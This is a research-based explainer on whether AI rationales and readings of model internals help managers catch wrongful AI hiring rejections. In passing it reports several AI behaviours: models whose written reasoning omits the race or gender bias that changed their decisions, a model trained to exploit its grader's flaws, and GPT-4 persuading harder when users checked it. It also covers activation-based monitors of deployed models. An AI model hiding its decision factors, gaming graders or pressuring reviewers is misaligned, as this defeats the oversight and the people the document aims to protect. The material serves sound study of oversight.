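Few managers will know how often their tool's text leaves out what decided a case. A manager who reads that Owen has limited experience can judge only whether this is true and whether it sounds like a good reason. The text could still help by prompting the manager to check the application, or do harm if the reason sounds sensible enough that the manager sees no need to read further. Researchers test which effect occurs by giving some people a recommendation with reasons and others the same recommendation without them.

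### Screening with and without a rationale

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to the payroll manager's work. It took place at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. There, 72 experts and 156 community members screened 48 real entries to the 2024 health equity challenge, deciding only whether each met the minimum standard to go forward. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, recommended passing or failing each entry. The researchers randomly varied whether screeners saw no AI recommendation, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationales were plausible prose, like the paragraph about Owen, and didn't show how GPT-4 had reached its recommendations.

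Lane and colleagues have published several versions of their results, and the figures differ. A 2025 conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, covers 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. They made better decisions than people working alone, whether they saw only the recommendation or a written rationale as well. Adding the rationale made them more likely to follow the recommendation but did not further improve their decisions.

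A 2026 version is less favourable to rationales, reporting that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Both versions find that adding a rationale to a recommendation brings no benefit, but they differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI at all.

In the 2026 version, according to Wright, screeners who saw rationales were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, and they turned down more entries that an independent expert panel thought should go forward. These are mistakes like Marta's rejection. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the same version, adds that these screeners also let through fewer weak entries. It reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI in both AI conditions,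 compared with 54% when screeners had not seen its recommendation. An employer that tracked only the override rate would have seen little difference between the two screens, although the one with rationales led to more wrongful rejections.

The effect of a rationale depended on the type of criterion it addressed. Screeners for MIT Solve could settle objective criteria from the facts, while subjective criteria called for an opinion. In the earliest version of the paper, AI help made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry, with or without a rationale. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, adding a rationale made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were swayed as much as other screeners.

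In the payroll office, the manager can check an objective reason such as "no certificate" against Marta's file. "Limited experience compared with others in the pool" is largely subjective, and it will seem fair to anyone who already thinks Owen is middling. The rationale is therefore likely to have the most influence in borderline cases, where a forbidden factor is also most likely to change the result.

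However, Lane and colleagues found that screeners who engaged more closely with a recommendation to fail an entry on objective criteria, as measured by mouse clicks, were more likely to overrule it. The link was stronger when they had a rationale to read. The rationale may have given careful screeners something specific to check. But, as the researchers recognise, screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more because they were looking for grounds to overrule. The clicks also don't show whether screeners were right to overrule. According to the 2026 version of the paper, rationales led on average to fewer "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly rejects bad advice.

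The standard for a good decision here is the expert panel's opinion, because nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded. The results show that rationales moved screeners away from what experts would have chosen, but they don't establish that the rationales caused factual errors.

An experiment with factual answers gives a similar but less certain result. Cohen, Kraus and colleagues compared showing people a fluent explanation with showing them only the model's numerical estimate of the chance that its answer was right. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people caught 16.2% of the model's mistakes with the explanation and 37.5% with the estimate. The researchers first presented this as a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they revised their paper and reported that the differences among the four kinds of support they had tested were not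 quite statistically significant (p = .055).

### Which flaws readers notice

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws people overlook in an AI's written reasoning, something Lane's experiment does not show about its screeners. The researchers recruited 800 people online and showed each of them one picture with a short scenario, an AI verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the chain of thought behind the verdict. They planted one of three flaws in some of the chains: an omission, which skipped a fact or step that the conclusion needed; a contradiction; or an invented detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the scenario. The rest had no flaws. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

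| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) | Missed the flaw and still agreed with or trusted the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 3.23 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 | 13.0% |

Readers were much worse at spotting omissions than the other flaws, and the 39.4% detection rate for omissions overstates their ability, since 15.5% reported errors in clean text. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.7 for omissions and 1.5 for contradictions. If the payroll manager read 800 rationales, 80 of which left out something important, and performed at these rates, the manager would query about 32 of the 80 and about 112 of the other 720, so fewer than one query in four would concern a real omission.

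Flawed reasoning lowered trust mainly among the people who noticed the flaw. Their trust averaged 1.99, compared with 3.12 among those who missed it, which was almost the same as among people who had read text without flaws. An employer therefore can't rely on flawed reasoning to make managers wary.

Wording also affected how often readers reported errors. Park and colleagues rewrote some chains with words like "might" and "perhaps", and others with "clearly" and "without doubt". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, and the difference was largest for omissions. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so a survey of managers' trust in the tool would not have revealed the effect. These percentages are well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flaw, which suggests that they include the texts without flaws. If so,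 confident wording may have made people less willing to object to anything, as well as worse at recognising errors.

Omissions are also the flaw that matters most in screening. A manager can find a contradiction by reading the rationale, and an invented detail by checking the rationale against the application. But nothing in the text shows that a fact was omitted. A short rationale for rejecting an applicant has to leave out most of a long file, so the manager can't treat every missing fact as suspicious.

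A manager has some chance of catching the omission if the missing fact is in the file. Suppose the tool's paragraph about Marta discussed her CV's layout and her short time in her latest job, but not her nine years in payroll. Someone who had read the application first would probably notice. For most of Park's omissions, the reader could likewise use the picture and the scenario to work out what was missing. The paragraph about Owen is harder to fault because its argument is complete, even though it omits the tool's reason for rejecting him. Readers would probably catch that less than 39% of the time.

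Park's participants had advantages that the manager lacks. They read one case and were first asked whether the reasoning contained an error. A manager on the three-hundredth rejection of the week has no such prompt. On the other hand, some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating, which would make them look less observant than they were. Moral verdicts also differ from hiring decisions because people bring strong intuitions to them. But omissions were the most common flaw even in the chains of thought from six models that the researchers had not edited.

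### Readers who know that the model can be wrong

One precaution is to tell managers that the tool makes mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who had been given that warning. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, so someone who believes that a model is usually right may read its reasoning for signs that it is right again.

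The 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned a language model for several minutes, and answered again. The researchers chose questions so that the model answered three of the four correctly, and taught participants ways to cross-examine it, such as asking about each option separately and demanding detailed reasons.

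People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds people gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. People could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but talking to a mistaken model usually made them more confident in its wrong answer.

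In a second study, participants read a model's long answers and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, including the wrong ones. A manager who searches Owen's file for evidence of limited experience could likewise become more confident in the AI's decision, even if it is wrong, because any applicant can look inexperienced compared with someone else.

Professional knowledge gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that people without medical training deferred to AI advice on skin cancer even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch the error. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, published in *Nature Medicine* that August,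 in which the physicians worked in primary care. The results suggested that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

Lane's experts, by contrast, were no harder to sway than other screeners. One plausible reason is that a skin lesion is either cancerous or not, and doctors learn to recognise the signs, whereas experience with early-stage projects may not give screeners a comparable way to check a fluent argument. If so, a payroll manager's expertise would help when checking a qualification but not when deciding whether a borderline applicant is promising enough. However, Lane's screeners and the physicians did different tasks with different AI systems, so this explanation needs a direct test.

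### When another model does the reviewing

If managers have trouble with written reasoning, the employer might have a second language model read it first and pass on only the doubtful cases. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied five language models as reviewers of this kind. No people took part, so the results are not direct evidence about human managers.

The reviewing models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Each recommendation either met all the requirements or broke exactly one, and the customer reviews on the screen always included one that exposed any fault. The researchers kept the recommendation and customer reviews the same and changed only the account of how the first model had reached its choice. Some reviewers saw no account, and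 others saw a four-step summary. In a third version, the first model claimed to have checked each requirement in turn. In a fourth, it also claimed to have double-checked the requirement that a faulty choice broke.

Reviewers caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations with every kind of account, despite the false assurances. But the more thorough the account looked, the more of the sound recommendations they rejected: 39% with no account, 50% with the summary and 60% with either of the long versions. They had become more suspicious, which is a change in criterion, but no worse at telling good recommendations from bad.

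The effect varied greatly between models. Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba, rejected 58% of sound recommendations when given no account and 96% when given the longest one. It was about as confident in those wrong rejections as in its correct approvals, so an employer could not have used its confidence to filter them out. Two Claude models from Anthropic changed much less.

In about 60% of these false alarms, the reviewing model's stated reason was that a customer review didn't identify the restaurant. The researchers then labelled each review with the restaurant's name, which took almost no effort. That reason was not found again, and Qwen's false-alarm rate with the longest account fell from 96% to 65%. A payroll tool that quotes "two years in post" should likewise show which job it refers to.

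If the payroll employer's checking model behaved like the average of the five, adding a detailed account would make it query about 430 of the 720 sound rejections instead of about 280, so the manager would have about 150 more files to open. That might be worthwhile if it caught more cases like Marta's, but in Chen's experiment the models caught nearly everything without the account.

The fault was always visible in that experiment, but omissions are harder to spot. Park and colleagues gave their flawed chains to six models, which, like people, noticed omissions least often. The models' success also depended on the instructions. In one comparison, asking generally about errors caught 31% of omissions, while asking specifically about missing steps caught 90% but also raised a false alarm on half of the clean chains. A checking model could therefore help find rationales that ignore Marta's experience,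 but it would also raise many unnecessary queries. If it sees only the application and the text, it has no more access than the manager to the reason for Owen's rejection.

### Putting the evidence beside the text

Lane's results suggest that written reasons do the most harm when readers can't check them. The natural remedy is to show the source next to each claim. For example, the claim "no payroll certificate" would appear beside the attachments the tool examined.

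Written reasons can draw attention away from sources. In a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, some participants saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, some saw an explanation of why it was uncertain, and the rest saw only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Of the people without a written explanation, 83% opened both source documents for every claim, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty.

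Participants who read less evidence did not clearly accept more wrong verdicts. Participants accepted the AI's wrong verdicts in 35.5% of cases without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences could be due to chance. The result is more encouraging than Lane's, perhaps because Warren's explanations pointed to particular passages, so a reader could often spot a misreading from the explanation itself. One participant recalled that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

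The study can't show how much the documents helped, however, because every participant had them. People still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Some also judged the documents by superficial signs, such as whether they contained statistics.

Where evidence appears strongly affects whether people look at it. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked on links to outside web pages only 22–28% of the time. In their own study, the documents opened in the same window, and all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. An employer should therefore display the scanned certificate beside the rationale rather than behind a link to the document store.

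Some reviewers may prefer not to see an AI's reasoning. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, describes research by Alex Chan in which people acting as lending officers considered real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the explanation could have shown that race or gender played a part. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on repayment. A manager with a deadline to fill a vacancy has a similar reason not to check what affected a candidate's score.

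In Owen's case, a link to his employment dates would confirm that he has a little over three years' experience. This would make the tool's paragraph look more reliable, but the manager would learn nothing about the deduction.

### Arguments on both sides

Recchia and colleagues tried another remedy in the first of their two studies. Half of the participants read two arguments the model had written, one for each possible answer, before they began questioning it. The researchers wanted them to consider that the model might be wrong before they decided to agree with it.

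Participants in the two-sided group moved less towards the model's answer than the other half did, and they were right more often when that answer was wrong. Overall, they were right in 73% of cases, compared with 69% for people who had not read the arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had not planned in advance the analysis that showed the improvement on the model's mistakes, so it needs repeating. The two-sided group's probability estimates were also slightly less accurate.

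An employer might accept this trade if wrongful rejections were its main concern. According to Okoone, the 2026 version of Lane's paper recommends trying reasons for and against, statements of the model's uncertainty, and an explicit invitation to disagree. These were proposals for future work, and the MIT Solve experiment did not test them.

Two-sided reasons might help Owen somewhat. The manager would read that he has the certificate and meets the experience requirement, but that many applicants have done the job for longer. This correctly presents him as a close case, whereas the one-sided paragraph presents him as a weak one, and the manager might then interview him. But the same model writes both arguments, and if it does not mention the gap when arguing for rejection, it probably won't mention it when arguing for an interview.

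### Questions instead of conclusions

A screen could also hold back the recommendation and show the manager questions. The manager would look at Marta's scan to answer "Which attachment shows the payroll certificate?" To answer "How many years of payroll experience does this person have?", the manager would count Owen's months before reading that they were too few.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that made people think before they could accept AI advice. These interfaces reduced overreliance without eliminating it, and people disliked the most effective ones most. If an employer lets managers choose their own screen, they will therefore probably choose one that reduces overreliance less.

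Buçinca and other colleagues later tried explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the mistake a person would probably make. As the title of *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) indicates, this can make people better at deciding for themselves. That would help a manager over a career, but it is a different benefit from catching a wrong rejection today.

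Trial sessions for Warren's study give a more direct hint that the question reviewers are asked affects how much attention they give the AI's reasoning. When people were first asked to decide whether each claim was true, they tended to concentrate on the documents and ignore the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers wanted to study how people use AI advice, so they instead asked whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and added a time limit. Attention then shifted to the AI. Only five people took part in these sessions, and the question and time limit changed together, so this is an observation rather than a finding. Still, most employers ask the second kind of question, such as "Do you confirm this rejection?", which directs the manager to the tool's reasoning. Asking "Does this applicant meet the requirements?" would direct the manager to the application instead.

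Letting the manager question the tool is riskier. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious clothing company's brands deserved investment. When the employees tried to check its answers, GPT-4 often responded with more persuasion, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing".

Questioning did sometimes work for Recchia's participants. They reached the right answer in 72 conversations with a model whose own answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught a contradiction in its replies, pieced the answer together from them, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer this time. A manager could likewise ask why someone with Owen's experience passed and Owen did not, but would still need a rerun to check the reply.

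## Using readings of a model's internal activity

If the manager can't trust the tool's account of Owen's rejection, somebody could examine the network that produced it. A language model converts each word it reads into a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer of the network calculates a new list from the last. These numbers, called *activations*, can hold information that the model uses without writing it down, but a person can't interpret them unaided.

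Readings of a model's internal activity matter more as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Researchers can read a model's activations with a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that translates them into text. These methods show what information was present in the network, but researchers need a further test to find out whether that information affected the decision.

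### A probe for one concept

To build a *probe* for career gaps, researchers could give the model several hundred applications with gaps and several hundred without, then average the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is a *direction*, a pattern of numbers that tends to be stronger when an application contains a gap. The probe measures how strongly the pattern appears in a new application. Suppose applications with gaps average 7 on this measure and those without average 3. If the cut-off is halfway, at 5, and Owen's application measures 8, the manager's screen would show "career gap detected".

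The probe may have learned the wrong concept. If most of the sample applicants with gaps were women, it may partly respond to gender. Even if the probe detected gaps perfectly, the manager would learn very little from it. Owen's dates are in his application and the tool read them, so we would expect to find a trace of the gap in the network. That trace doesn't show that the tool marked him down for the gap.

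A probe is more useful for detecting something the file doesn't state. For example, an employer may remove applicants' names, but the model may still infer their race from a college or student society. A probe could reveal that inference, although a manager reviewing the decision still wouldn't know whether it changed anyone's result.

### Splitting activity into many features

A probe detects only concepts that someone chose to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few patterns, or *features*, from a large dictionary, without anyone choosing the features in advance. A person or another language model then looks at the texts in which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "interrupted employment".

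*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes software that classifies a text as written by a person or an AI, and displays a card for each of the features that pushed the result most in either direction. The card gives the feature's label, a score for how well the label fits, how far the feature pushed the result, and how often it appeared in human and AI texts during training. The software also highlights the words where the feature was active. On a similar screen, Owen's manager might see "interrupted employment", a push towards "reject", and two highlighted dates.

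The push is part of that detector's calculation, because the detector computes its answer from the features. An ordinary hiring model doesn't use an autoencoder to make decisions, so the autoencoder's features would only approximate the model's activity, and software would have to estimate their effects, as it does with attribution scores for a large network. The label "interrupted employment" could also be wrong if the feature responds to any unusual date, or the dictionary might have no feature for whatever decided the case.

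A manager would also struggle with the number of readings. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. If 50 features were active at each of the 1,000 words in Owen's application, the manager would have 50,000 entries to look through.

Anthropic's researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole message before splitting them into features. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active word-by-word features were about arithmetic and digits, while the most active averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. The averaged feature is a much more useful summary, but averaging loses detail. When an AI judge had to pick out a message from ten using only the message's features,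 it succeeded 95% of the time with word-by-word features and 74% with averaged ones. Averaging might therefore lose a detail such as a single employment gap in a history of several jobs.

### Translating activity into sentences

A newer kind of tool describes activations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a set of activations and writes a short description of them. The other receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activations. Training rewards descriptions that make the estimate more accurate, so the text has to contain information about the activations.

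For Owen, the manager might read, "Applicant with an interrupted career; the assessment is likely to raise doubts about commitment." This is much easier to follow than a list of features, and nobody had to ask about gaps first. But the training doesn't require each sentence to be true, so an invented detail can remain if the description as a whole helps to rebuild the numbers.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four such tools released by Anthropic. Another model could use the tools' descriptions to answer questions about the topic, tone or grammar of the original text with 79% to 86% accuracy. But the original text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave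 three other names.

These percentages don't measure how often the tools are wrong about the model's thinking, because a true statement about that thinking could count as unsupported if it wasn't in the text. A manager could check a claim about Owen's employment dates against his application, but has no similar way to check a claim that the model doubted his commitment.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby words. They therefore read the descriptions for themes. A theme such as "interrupted career" that recurs throughout the reading would deserve more attention than a single mention of a dismissal in 2021. Both findings are based on claims about the input text, so it is uncertain how well they apply to claims about the model's reasoning.

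Translation also takes a lot of computation. The tool writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each token it examines, so translating all of a 1,500-token application would produce about 750,000 tokens. Somebody would have to choose a few tokens to examine, and might miss the one that mattered.

### Changing the activity to test a reading

To find out whether a factor affected the decision, researchers can remove its trace from the activations and let the model finish. If *v* is the activations at one word, *u* is the direction for career gaps, scaled to a length of one, and *b* is the halfway value, the edited activations are:

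v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the probe's measurement. Owen's is 8 and *b* is 5, so the edit subtracts three units of the gap pattern and leaves everything else unchanged. An application with no gap and a measurement of 3 would gain two units. Both would then measure 5, so that direction would no longer distinguish them. If Owen's rejection becomes an invitation after the edit, the pattern affected his result.

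In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this kind of edit to study race and gender bias in hiring. They first measured the bias from the models' outputs. They gave language models real résumés from IT workers, with the names changed to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt included little other information, this instruction kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

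Karvonen and Marks made the prompt more like a real employer's by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from public careers pages, and sometimes an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For one model, Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

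The researchers suspected that Meta's references to people "from all backgrounds" had caused this, but the gaps stayed about the same when they took such phrases out. Asking three commercial models to reason in writing before deciding removed the gap in one setting, but the top-10% instruction brought it back. An employer could therefore test a tool with one prompt, find no bias, and introduce bias later by adding a paragraph about the company.

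None of this appeared in the written reasoning. In the conditions with significant bias, keyword searches and a review by another model found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks then examined the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, on the 63 résumés for which its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. None of that reasoning acknowledged either, so a manager who read all of it would have found only neutral reasons.

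Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four models, at every word and every layer. They had found the race and gender directions in a separate set of artificial scenarios, so the edit wasn't fitted to the résumés. The edit reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point in most settings and less than 2.5 points in all of them.

The edit also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race. Models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges Howard or Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Editing a race direction found elsewhere greatly reduced this gap, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college names and used it, rather than responding only to prestige or region.

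This is much stronger evidence than a probe's reading alone, because changing the activity changed the decisions. The side effects were mostly small. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and average interview rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit that set the directions to zero instead of the halfway value left some models unable to give valid answers.

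The results are still averages over many résumés. They show that race affected the interview rate and that the edit nearly removed the difference, but they don't show that any particular applicant deserved an interview. The study also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. An edit for career gaps might not work as well.

#### When an edit changes nothing

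A failed edit is hard to interpret. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet about a carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that it had planned to end on "rabbit" before it began the second line. They edited the text description of the model's activations to refer to a mouse, converted it back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The new rhyme appeared only about half the time. To explain the failures, they suggest that the plan may have been spread over several words, or may have mattered more at another layer.

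*The Culture Within* (2026) likewise looked for sparse autoencoder features that showed when a model was about to depart from a cultural norm stated in its prompt. In one model, Qwen, a few features predicted this well, but changing them affected the answer much less than their predictive power suggested. They may have reflected the decision without causing it. If a feature labelled "interrupted employment" behaved like this, it would be active in most rejections of applicants with employment gaps, but switching it off would reverse few of those rejections.

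If editing the gap direction leaves Owen's result unchanged, the gap might be irrelevant, or the model might have stored it in another form. If the result changes, the tester should apply an edit of the same size in a random direction to check whether any disturbance would have changed a borderline score.

In Owen's case, it is simpler to change the dates in his application and resubmit it. Editing the model's internal activity is more useful for something like race, because so many details in a file can suggest it that nobody can be sure of removing them all.

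### How far the developers trust their own tools

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inside of the company's models, published an account of how its priorities had shifted over the past year. For years it had mainly aimed to explain completely how a network produces its behaviour. According to Lindsey, that has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

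Lindsey is more optimistic about translating activity into text. Anthropic is starting to use such tools as the basis of monitors for deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

These positions are consistent, because a monitor can be useful even if it is often wrong. Investigators use it to pick out a few conversations among a great many, and they look for other evidence before they act. A manager who has to confirm or overrule a rejection the same afternoon would need a much more reliable reading, unless someone could check it in that time.

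### Auditing a system and explaining one decision

An audit gives investigators time to check what a reading suggests. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the translated activations and found that the model seemed to keep representing the user as a native Russian speaker, well before it replied. This led them to suspect a fault in the training data. They searched the data and confirmed the fault when they found questions that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

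They also tested AI agents as auditors of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Agents with the translation tool were better at discovering why the model behaved oddly, and could do so without its training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

Explaining a single ordinary decision has proved harder. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether readings help predict the effect of changing a prompt. In one case, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

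The researchers collected many such cases. They asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour, sometimes with only the transcript and sometimes with readings as well. Sparse autoencoders, translated activations and a tool that answers questions about activations all failed to improve the predictions. The readings changed some of the agent's answers, but they misled it about as much as they helped.

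The manager is likewise asking whether Owen's result would have changed without the gap in his career. Readings usually included both the relevant fact and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among cases where the edit made a difference, the translated text included an explicit statement that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. The manager would see "interrupted career" and "likely rejection" and would have to guess whether the first led to the second.

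The predictor was an AI agent, so a person might do better or worse. But three of the four researchers had worked on the translation tool, so they probably weren't trying to make it look bad. They also tried other predictor models and had an AI search overnight for better ways to use the tools, without success.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the tools did better in audits of specially trained models. A hidden purpose shows up as something out of place, such as a reference to grading errors in the middle of a recipe. In an ordinary decision, the cause is usually a fact in the prompt. We would expect to find Owen's gap in the activations whether or not it was the reason he didn't get the interview.

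They also question how much the readings contributed to published investigations, including the one about Russian. In each of the four they examined, another model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. If that holds generally, an auditor might get the same ideas with less effort by asking a capable model, and then test them by changing the prompt.

An audit can also compare decisions across many files. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave people a tool that listed the features of a news-sorting model with an error rate for each, and asked them which features were associated with mistakes. An analyst at the payroll employer could similarly sort features by rejection rate. If "interrupted employment" came near the top, the analyst could confirm the cause by rerunning the model.

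Owen could benefit from the audit even if no one explained his own rejection. If it confirmed the deduction, the employer could correct the tool and reassess everyone with a gap. An audit is less likely to help Marta, because whatever kept her scan from loading properly may have affected few other people. An audit of a tool's spring version also doesn't establish how the autumn version treats gaps.

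### Whether readings help people overrule decisions

No published experiment appears to test whether people accept or overrule individual decisions more accurately when they see readings from a probe, a sparse autoencoder or an activation translator. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses a dashboard that would show chatbot users which internal features were influencing an answer and warn them about possible errors.

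The closest experiments use *concept bottleneck models*, which developers build to compute every decision from a set of named concepts. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), people classify emails with such a model, and some of them can switch a detected feature on or off to see whether the classification changes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby et al. (2025) gave similar controls, as sliders, to experts diagnosing skin conditions and to lay people playing blackjack.

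If a payroll manager turned off "career gap" in a concept bottleneck model and Owen's result changed from "reject" to "interview", the manager would know that the gap had mattered. This works because the developer built the model to decide from such concepts. In an ordinary language model, turning off a feature might have little effect even if the gap mattered, as *The Culture Within* found with its features. Evidence that people work well with a concept bottleneck model would therefore not show that they could use readings from the hiring tool.

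There is little reason to assume that readings of a model's internal activity would avoid the problems of other explanations. A manager may trust a sentence that seems to come from inside the model more than an ordinary rationale, while having even less in the file to check it against. An employer that wants to show managers these readings should first test them on cases with deliberately planted errors, showing the readings to some managers and not to others.

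### When the model is closed

Most employers wouldn't be able to run this test. An organisation that uses a closed model through an online service sends and receives text, and usually has no access to the model's activations. Its software supplier often has no access either. Karvonen and Marks could test GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash only through their inputs and outputs, and made their internal edits on four open-weight models.

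The developer of a closed model can take readings, as Anthropic does, but an employer can't repeat them. A supplier that runs an open-weight model has more options. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and ready-made translators for several open models. The main stage of training a new translator for one mid-sized model took a day and a half on 16 specialised AI chips. Somebody with the right expertise then has to interpret the output.

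If the model is closed, the payroll employer can still resubmit applications with one fact changed. Karvonen and Marks identified the 63 résumés this way.

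## Setting up a review that can change the outcome

Reruns, comparisons and second readings take staff time, so the payroll employer has to decide who will do them, on which files, and what to do when a reviewer finds a problem. Two regulators have published advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, and its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) surveys ways to make human oversight effective. The ICO's audit toolkit lists what the British regulator expects of organisations whose staff review AI decisions. Neither document is a tested procedure, but experiments are relevant to several of the steps.

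### Choosing and training the reviewer

Under the toolkit, reviewers should have suitable qualifications and training, a manageable caseload, and enough independence to influence senior managers. The organisation should write that independence into job descriptions and reporting lines.

Reviewers with the formal authority to change a decision may still be discouraged from using it. Counsellors in the Polish labour offices seldom changed a profile, and EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Australian officials had the power to stop wrong debt notices from Robodebt, a welfare debt system that ran from 2016 to 2019. But their targets rewarded the number of notices they issued, and many let notices through without a proper check. The payroll employer should therefore not choose a reviewer whose bonus depends on filling the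 post quickly, such as a recruiter. A senior member of the payroll team has less reason to hurry and knows what the certificate looks like.

The reviewer also needs a standard that didn't come from an AI. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say over hiring, but AI was defining job qualifications, drafting interview scoring guides and summarising conversations with candidates. Suppose a chatbot drafted the payroll advert and added "continuous employment history" to the requirements. A manager who carefully compared Owen's application with that advert would conclude the tool was right. Somebody who knows the job should settle the requirements before the employer switches the tool on.

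Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters, particularly junior ones, were losing skills. The evidence comes from recruiters' own accounts, not tests of their work, but it is a reason to have reviewers judge some applications without AI.

EDPS recommends training reviewers on cases that the system got wrong, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. The payroll manager could study an unread scan like Marta's and a hidden deduction like Owen's to learn that only some errors are visible in the file. The employer should also say which mistake it considers worse, because a manager who minds a wasted interview more than a lost candidate will rarely overrule a rejection.

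### Making the reviewer think first

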